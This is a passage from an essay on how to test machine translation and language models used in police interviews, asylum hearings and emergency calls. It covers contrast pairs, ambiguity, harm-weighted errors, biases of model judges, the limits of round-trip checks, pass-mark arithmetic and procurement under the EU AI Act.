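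A current model would probably translate many of the documented sentences correctly, but that would be weak evidence of how it handles new ones, because the best-known cases are widely cited online as examples of bad translation. A model that correctly translates "Can I search the car?" may have learned the answer from articles about the Kansas ruling. A fairer test would use new sentences built the same way, such as a witness's statement that a child slipped out of his arms on the stairs.

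## How to test for intended meaning

A test for interviews would have to start from what people say in police stations, asylum offices and clinics, then check what someone who reads only the translation believes. No published test does both, but most of the parts exist. The steps below that borrow from existing research include the researchers' names. The others are proposals that still need to be tried on real interviews.

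### Choosing what to test

Test items should come from case records, because people under questioning say things that test writers don't think of. Each item needs the speaker's original words, the question that prompted them, a note of who was speaking to whom, and a written statement of what the speaker meant. Burkert and colleagues wrote such a "target meaning" for all but the plainest sentences in M-GATE, and added sample translations worth 5, 3 and 1 points for the hardest. They could decide what each sentence meant because they had chosen the sentences themselves. For a real suspect's words, several speakers of the same variety of the language would have to read the whole exchange and write the target meaning together.

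Records of real interviews are hard to get. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, describes a November 2025 workshop where researchers, police, officials and companies discussed how to evaluate language models for British policing. One task they tried was translating a foreign-language recording from a suspect's phone. Participants wanted tests on real police data, since invented data is often too clean, and recommended that forces share a store of anonymised or synthetic material. A reasonable compromise is to keep the grammar and situation of a real utterance but change the names, places and objects. This also helps with famous cases, which may appear in a model's training data. Burkert and colleagues guard against that problem by keeping their test sentences private and publishing only examples.

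Contrast pairs test whether a system preserves a distinction better than single sentences do. Each pair has two items with nearly the same words or dictionary meaning but different intended meanings. For example, the suspect in California said "se me cayó en las gradas", the ordinary Spanish way to report that someone fell by accident. A test writer can pair it with "la dejé caer en las gradas", roughly "I let her fall on the steps", which normally describes a deliberate act. Both answer the question "What happened with her?"

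Suppose a system translates both the accidental and the deliberate statement as "I dropped her on the steps." Someone who checks each translation separately with a dictionary will accept both, because "drop" can mean either, so the system scores 100%. If the system earns credit only when an English reader can tell the accident from the deliberate act, it scores 0%, because the two translations are identical. The table shows this system and three other invented ones.

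| Output for the accident | Output for the deliberate act | Each checked with a dictionary | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| I dropped her | I dropped her | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| I dropped her by accident | I let her fall | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| I dropped her by accident | I dropped her by accident | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| She fell | I let her fall | 2 of 2 | 0 |

Each output has to convey its own target meaning, not merely differ from the others, as the last row shows. "She fell" differs from "I let her fall", but it leaves out the man's involvement, which he had admitted.

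The third row matters because some models give one answer to everything. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios, and three gave the same answer every time. A model that does this scores 50% on a balanced test of single items but zero on pairs. Testing in pairs also lowers the score from guessing, since a model that is right half the time by luck gets both members of a pair right only a quarter of the time.

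A pair can also keep the words the same and change the context. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, built a test this way from 300 everyday questions. "Have you done your homework?" is a plain question by default. It becomes a scolding when a father says it to a daughter who is playing a video game, and an admission when a panicked student says it to her classmates. The wrong options are meanings that the same question has in other contexts, so matching words doesn't help. On the 400 hardest items, people chose the expected meaning 88% of the time. The best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, managed 67%. (The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

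The night watchman's answer suits this kind of pair. If the officer asks who left the door open, "j'ai dû la laisser ouverte" is a guess that he left it open himself. If the officer asks why he left it open, the same words mean that he had to, perhaps because the lock was broken. A good system would translate the two answers differently, but a phone app that receives one sentence at a time can't. The test should therefore give each product exactly as much context as it gets in use.

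Pairs of this sort help developers find faults, but because they are deliberately hard, the share a system gets wrong is not its error rate in ordinary interviews. To measure that rate, the suite also needs a separate set of items drawn at random from complete interviews. Most of these items will be routine.

### Asking what the speaker committed to

It is more useful to ask readers who see only the translation what the speaker has committed to than to ask whether the translation is accurate, because people asked about accuracy tend to compare words. Hale's and Berk-Seligson's mock jurors were roughly such readers, though some could also follow the Spanish. Someone who has read "se me cayó" already knows that the fall was an accident, and may read that into "I dropped her".

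For the fall on the steps, the readers could start with an open question, such as "What does he say happened?", because a direct question about intent would give them a hint that the officer in California didn't have. They would then answer "Did he mean her to fall?" with yes, no or "he doesn't say". They need the last option because it is the right answer for "I dropped her". Other items need other questions, such as "Did she see the soldiers, or did someone tell her about them?", "How sure is he of the day?" and "Is she refusing, agreeing or just listening?"

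A group of Spanish speakers would answer the same questions from the original, with the same context. Suppose 18 of 20 Spanish speakers think the fall was an accident and two can't tell, while among 20 English readers five think it was an accident, six think it was deliberate and nine can't tell. The translation has then lost most of what the man conveyed. Nobody has to decide what he really intended, because the target is what a Spanish-speaking listener would have understood. The comparison has the same weakness as Hale's experiment, because the two groups may differ in how readily they say they can't tell.

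Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, automated a version of this. A language model writes questions about a source sentence and answers them twice, first from the source and then from the translation, which software has turned back into English. If the answers differ, one of the translations is probably wrong. To check the method, they had GPT-4o insert errors into translations of texts about COVID-19. The answers overlapped much more when the inserted error was a misspelling (0.82, where 1 means identical) than when it changed the meaning (0.50).

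The method would need adapting for interviews. The model writes its questions from a list of facts in the source, and that list may well leave out "I think". Ki and colleagues also count a change in the strength of an adjective, such as "small" to "very small", as a minor error. That is fair for health advice, but a lawyer may care whether a witness saw a knife or a very small knife. People would have to write the questions about certainty, intent and agreement. When the translation is into English and the official reads English, the back-translation step is unnecessary.

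Testing the same item in several formats helps to locate a failure. *VakyArth* (2026), a test of Indian languages, asks the model to pick the best of four interpretations, with the literal reading among the wrong ones, to label whether a statement follows from an utterance, contradicts it or does neither, and to translate the utterance into English. If a model picks "it was an accident" but translates the Spanish as "I dropped her", it has understood the Spanish and translated it badly, and a better instruction might fix that. If it also picks the wrong interpretation, a better instruction is less likely to help.

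### Items where the right answer is doubt

Some utterances have no single meaning that a careful reader could recover. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means in order to interpret an insurance policy. His question presupposed that there was one correct answer and that the model could supply it. Critics have mostly attacked only the second assumption.

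Test writers make the same assumption when they throw out items that people disagree about. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators chose the same meaning. Burkert and colleagues left out intentionally ambiguous sentences because translating a sentence into another language and back forces a system to choose one meaning. Both choices are sensible for ranking models, but they would have removed the "um-hum" that an officer took for a confession, and probably many of the other utterances that cause trouble in interviews.

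A test suite for interviews should include ambiguous statements and give credit to a system that preserves the ambiguity, flags it or asks for clarification. For example, the Japanese "Nagutta" ("hit") names neither person. If it appears without context, the translations "I hit him" and "He hit me" should fail, and "[someone] hit [someone]; the speaker does not say who" should pass. For an ambiguous "um-hum", writing "um-hum" next to the officer's question is enough.

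A system could score well on these items by flagging everything, so each doubtful item needs a clear partner, such as "Ore ga nagutta" ("I'm the one who hit him"), for which a flag counts as an error. If a system flags 5% of clear renditions, an interview of 200 renditions has about ten needless interruptions, and the officer will soon start to ignore all the flags.

### Raters, disagreement and severity

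The raters who check the original utterances should come from the speaker's own community, because sharing a language is not enough. A Bolivian doctor misunderstood a Cuban family's "intoxicado", and a Spaniard might misunderstand a Mexican woman's "jefe". The raters should also see speech from different kinds of speakers. Calder and colleagues warn that transcription and summary tools may misrepresent children, people with learning difficulties and people speaking English as a second language.

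These raters will sometimes disagree. Professional linguists who scored M-GATE's round trips reached an agreement of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calder and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for summaries, because people who were at the same meeting can disagree about what it concluded, so there is no fixed answer to score a summary against.

When raters disagree, the usual remedy is to average the scores or take a majority vote, but for interviews this discards useful information. If three raters hear a polite refusal and two hear acceptance, the item should be marked as doubtful, because an officer who heard the same words ought to ask again. Test writers should also check their own readings against the raters'. GPT-4o wrote each of Arai and Ren's contexts to fit a particular intention, and the annotators' consensus matched that intention less often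 for requests and offers than for insults or rhetorical questions. The result for requests matters because police officers were trying to translate requests at the roadside.

Some errors do more harm than others. A participant at the policing workshop said that 95% accuracy sounds good, but the other 5% could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". Ogbonna and colleagues recommend weighting errors by harm so that those with serious consequences for justice get the closest scrutiny. The table gives one possible set of weights.

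| Weight | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wording only | "home" becomes "house" |
| 1 | The impression the speaker makes | "No, sir" becomes "No" |
| 5 | How sure the speaker is, or how they know | "I think it was Tuesday" becomes "It was Tuesday" |
| 25 | Who acted, whether they meant to, or whether they agreed | "She fell from my hands" becomes "I threw her" |

Context can make an error more serious. Losing "I think" from "I think it was him" belongs in the bottom row, because it turns a doubtful identification into a firm one. Under these weights, 25 missing "sirs" also count as much as one false confession. The suite should therefore report the number of errors with a weight of 25 separately from the total, so that a system can't offset them by handling politeness well.

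Engineers shouldn't set the weights alone. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest involving prosecutors and other lawyers, who know how an error affects a case later on. Defence lawyers, interpreters and people who have been interviewed through an interpreter should also have a say.

### Where a model can do the scoring

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that scores another system's output. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated translations into five languages, and its ratings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.73 or higher in every language. In an earlier study that used the same rating scheme, human raters correlated with one another at only 0.48. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, but it suggests that a model can stand in for one human rater on general quality.

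Nobody has shown that the same holds for hedges or intent, and several known biases suggest it may not. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises studies in which LLM judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o as a judge favours text that reads like a translation, most strongly in those same languages. This is a particular problem here because a word-for-word rendering usually reads like a translation. LLM judges also tend to prefer longer answers, whichever answer they see first, and answers from their own model family.

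Estimates of how much AI judges favour output from their own model family vary. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a translation system's built-in judge scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did in all twelve conditions, though the separate judge could have been stricter with everyone, which would explain part of the gap. Burkert and colleagues compared each of M-GATE's three judges with the other two and found favouritism of only 0.025 points on a five-point scale, nearly all of it from Google's judge. Their judges had the easier task of comparing one English sentence with another.

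MITRA-Swarm also found that, for 96.4% of items, the AI judge's total didn't match the errors it had listed, and the average gap was 16 points. The remedy is to have the judge list the errors and let an ordinary program calculate the score.

The hardest bias to notice is a preference for the majority reading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left a point open, the examiners split between two plausible readings, and 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the reading that two examiners shared. A developer who picks the AI judge that agrees best with most raters will probably reproduce the majority's reading. In an interview, the minority reading may be the one the speaker's own community would recognise.

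*BabelJudge* (2026) tests what an AI judge misses without using human annotators. The researchers damage a good response in a known way, so they already know which version is better, then show the judge both versions in both orders. For interviews, the damage could be deleting "I think", changing "I heard" to "I saw", or describing an accident as a deliberate act. A judge that misses four in ten deleted hedges shouldn't score hedges, however well it does on medical terms. People should still read everything the judge marks as serious, plus a random sample of what it passes.

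### Why a perfect round trip proves little

Round-trip translation is convenient, but it can hide an error completely. For example, an English-speaking woman might tell a Spanish-speaking detective through an app, "My business partner threw me under the bus," meaning that he betrayed her to save himself. If the app translates this word for word as "Mi socio me tiró debajo del autobús," the detective may think she is describing an attempted murder. Translating the Spanish back into English would still give her original sentence exactly.

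The idiom reappears in the back-translation because the app translated it word for word. The Spanish sentence describes someone literally being thrown under a bus, so using a different system to translate it back wouldn't help.

Back-translation can hide a loss of meaning. "Se me cayó el vaso" marks the fall as an accident, which "I dropped the glass" doesn't. But software translating the English back into Spanish may well choose the accidental form, because people usually drop glasses by accident. The result then matches the original and the test shows no loss, even though the English reader was never told that it was an accident.

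Ki and colleagues, whose method relies on translating back, argue that a good system is unlikely to hide errors this way and will at worst add new ones. The bus idiom is a counterexample, although health advice contains few such idioms. Burkert and colleagues accept that errors in the outward and return translations can cancel out. They also cite research from 2010 in which round-trip scores correlated with human ratings of the outward translation. Over thousands of sentences, round trips can show that one system is better than another, but a clean result for one sentence is weak evidence that it was translated correctly.

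A bad round-trip result deserves more attention than a good one. Google Translate turned "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" back into "Can I find the car", which exposed a real fault in the question asked at the Kansas roadside. But a good translation can also come back garbled, so round trips are best for finding suspicious sentences that a bilingual reader must then check. Nobody should use one to confirm that a sentence is correct.

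### Several wordings and several runs

A translation product sends the model an instruction along with the text, and small changes to the instruction can change the answer. Purushothama and colleagues worded each of their insurance questions in nine ways. For example, they offered "yes or no" or "no or yes", or asked whether the model agreed that the customer was covered. They tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, and in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model's answer changed with the wording.

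That figure overstates the problem, because some of the wordings are hard to follow. One asks whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, which would confuse many people too. Without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent about a third of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model, was fully consistent on only five scenarios, but in another 63 only one wording out of nine produced a different answer. Newer models may be more consistent, but a tester would have to check.

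Cao and colleagues used three wordings of each instruction in *PILAPS* and averaged the scores. For interviews, an average would hide dangerous errors, such as a system reporting an accident as a deliberate act under one wording in three. The suite should use the exact instruction that the product sends and at least three variations of it, and pass an item only if no wording produces a serious error.

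Identical wording doesn't guarantee identical answers either. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in 500 disputes based on real cases. The models sometimes picked a different side when asked exactly the same question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Burkert and colleagues explain that at zero a model always picks its highest-scoring next word, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied words scores highest. "Dropped" and "let fall" could easily have scores that close.

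Each item needs several runs as well as several wordings. With 300 items, four wordings and three runs, a tester has 3,600 outputs to check. The sample size is still 300, because twelve translations of one sentence are not independent evidence of how the system handles other sentences.

### Setting the pass mark

A system that makes no serious errors in a test may still make some in use, and simple arithmetic shows how many the test can rule out. Suppose the system's true rate of serious errors is *p* per rendition. The chance that it gets through 300 independent items without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

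(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

A serious error rate above 1% would have produced at least one serious error in more than 95% of 300-item tests. The rule of three approximates this upper bound when a test finds no serious errors, by dividing 3 by the number of items. Here that is 3/300, or about 1%.

Even a low rate of serious errors per rendition can affect most interviews, because each interview contains many renditions. If the rate is 1% and errors are independent, an interview of 200 renditions has about an 87% chance of at least one serious error (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and the expected number is two.

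Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 items without a serious error, since 3/3,000 is 0.001. Even then, the chance of at least one serious error in the interview could be as high as 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. The table extends the calculation.

| Items with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one serious error in 200 renditions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | more than 99% |
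| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

These figures are upper bounds, so a system that passes all 300 items may have an error rate far below 1% that the test is too small to show. With one serious error in 300 items, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The shakiest assumption is that errors are independent. A system that doesn't recognize "father" as a meaning of "jefe" will get the word wrong every time the woman says it. Clustered errors affect fewer interviews than the same number of independent errors would, but the affected interviews contain several each. Clustering also weakens the test, because 300 items from ten interviews provide less evidence than 300 items from 300 interviews.

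The bound also applies only to the kind of speech in the sample, so a test on 3,000 items of Mexican Spanish can't be used to set a bound for Tigrinya. If five readers each spent a minute judging each item, 3,000 items would take 250 hours for one language. That is a lot of work, but Yi and colleagues' raters made about three times as many judgments in a single study.

Ogbonna and colleagues report a consensus at the workshop that human experts should be the benchmark, and that police forces should define "good enough" before they buy or build a system. The courtroom and police studies show interpreters losing hedges and changing the speaker's intended meaning, but they don't give a rate of serious errors per rendition in police interviews. Anyone building a test suite would have to measure that rate by giving professional interpreters the same items under the same time pressure as the system.

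Comparing the error rates of interpreters and a machine also takes a large sample. If interpreters made serious errors in 1% of renditions and a machine in 2%, a test would need about 2,300 separate renditions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same items for both would probably reduce that number.

The choice of human to compare the software with matters as much as the number. Court and colleagues observe that press coverage often compares translation software with no help, even though the law requires qualified interpreters. If an interpreter is available by phone, the software should have to match the interpreter. If the alternative is a frightened relative or nothing, a weaker system may still be an improvement, but only if somebody has checked that no interpreter could be found. The comparison should also count errors still uncorrected at the end of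 the conversation, because an interpreter in the room can ask what someone meant and most software can't.

The pass mark can vary with the task. In the Kansas case, Judge Murguia made a similar distinction between asking a driver's name and asking for consent to a search. A wrong name is easy to correct, but a misunderstood "yes" can lead to an unlawful search. A police force could therefore accept a 300-item test for directions and names, and require 3,000 items or a human interpreter for consent, cautions and anything that might become a confession.

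### Who should run the tests

In September 2025, Court and colleagues visited an Ohio city's text-to-911 service, whose staff had no test results. The city bought the service from a software company, which said it used Microsoft's Azure platform for the translation. Staff said Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data, and the researchers never learned for certain which model it was. Ohio has a detailed policy on how state agencies plan for and buy AI, but nobody had written one for the city's departments.

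An Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker ran into trouble within one visit when they texted the way people in their communities normally do. A few speakers of each language could have found the same problems before the launch.

The city already had interpreters for voice calls, who handled about 4,000 of the 670,000 calls in 2024. Callers with little English therefore had a tested alternative if they could speak safely. Court and colleagues doubt that 911 was the best place to try out automatic translation. They want sellers to publish results for each language under realistic conditions, and buyers to study the failures and plan for them before signing. After the launch, they want community organisations to help monitor the service, with public scores, and both sides of the conversation to see the translation.

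The workshop in Britain reached similar conclusions about policing. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that independent researchers, companies and charities build the tests while the police supply the sensitive data. Some participants worried that officers who feared for their jobs might sabotage an evaluation. Officers who want the tool to succeed could also bias the evaluation in its favour, which is another reason to involve outsiders. Ogbonna and colleagues also warn against treating saved time as proof of success, because officers may be working faster by accepting whatever the software gives them.

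Ogbonna and colleagues recommend starting with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, before moving on to sexual offences. This protects victims, but it doesn't make the language easier to interpret. One of the inadvertent confessions that Filipović studied came from a man suspected of taking alcohol from a supermarket.

European Union law will eventually require some of this testing. The AI Act of 2024 sets extra duties for high-risk systems, including AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications and AI that police use to judge how reliable evidence is. The Act doesn't list translation as a high-risk use in itself. It also exempts a system that only does preparatory work for a decision and poses no significant risk, and its preamble gives "translation of initial documents" as an example.

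The exemption is reasonable for sorting letters that a translator will later retranslate, but much harder to defend for an asylum interview, where the translation becomes evidence and a changed verb can cause the claim to fail. A company that sells a tool for both purposes has an incentive to describe it as preparatory, though it has to document its reasons. A text translator for emergency calls might also fall outside the rules, because the Act's entry on emergency services covers AI that classifies calls or decides whom to send help to first.

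The duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as asylum and policing, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

From then on, companies that sell high-risk systems will have to state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act leaves the choice of measure largely open, so a company could report a word-level score that treats "I dropped her" as correct for both Spanish sentences. The rules don't bind the Home Office, British police forces or a city in Ohio, but those buyers can still specify the measure, the languages and the pass mark in their contracts.
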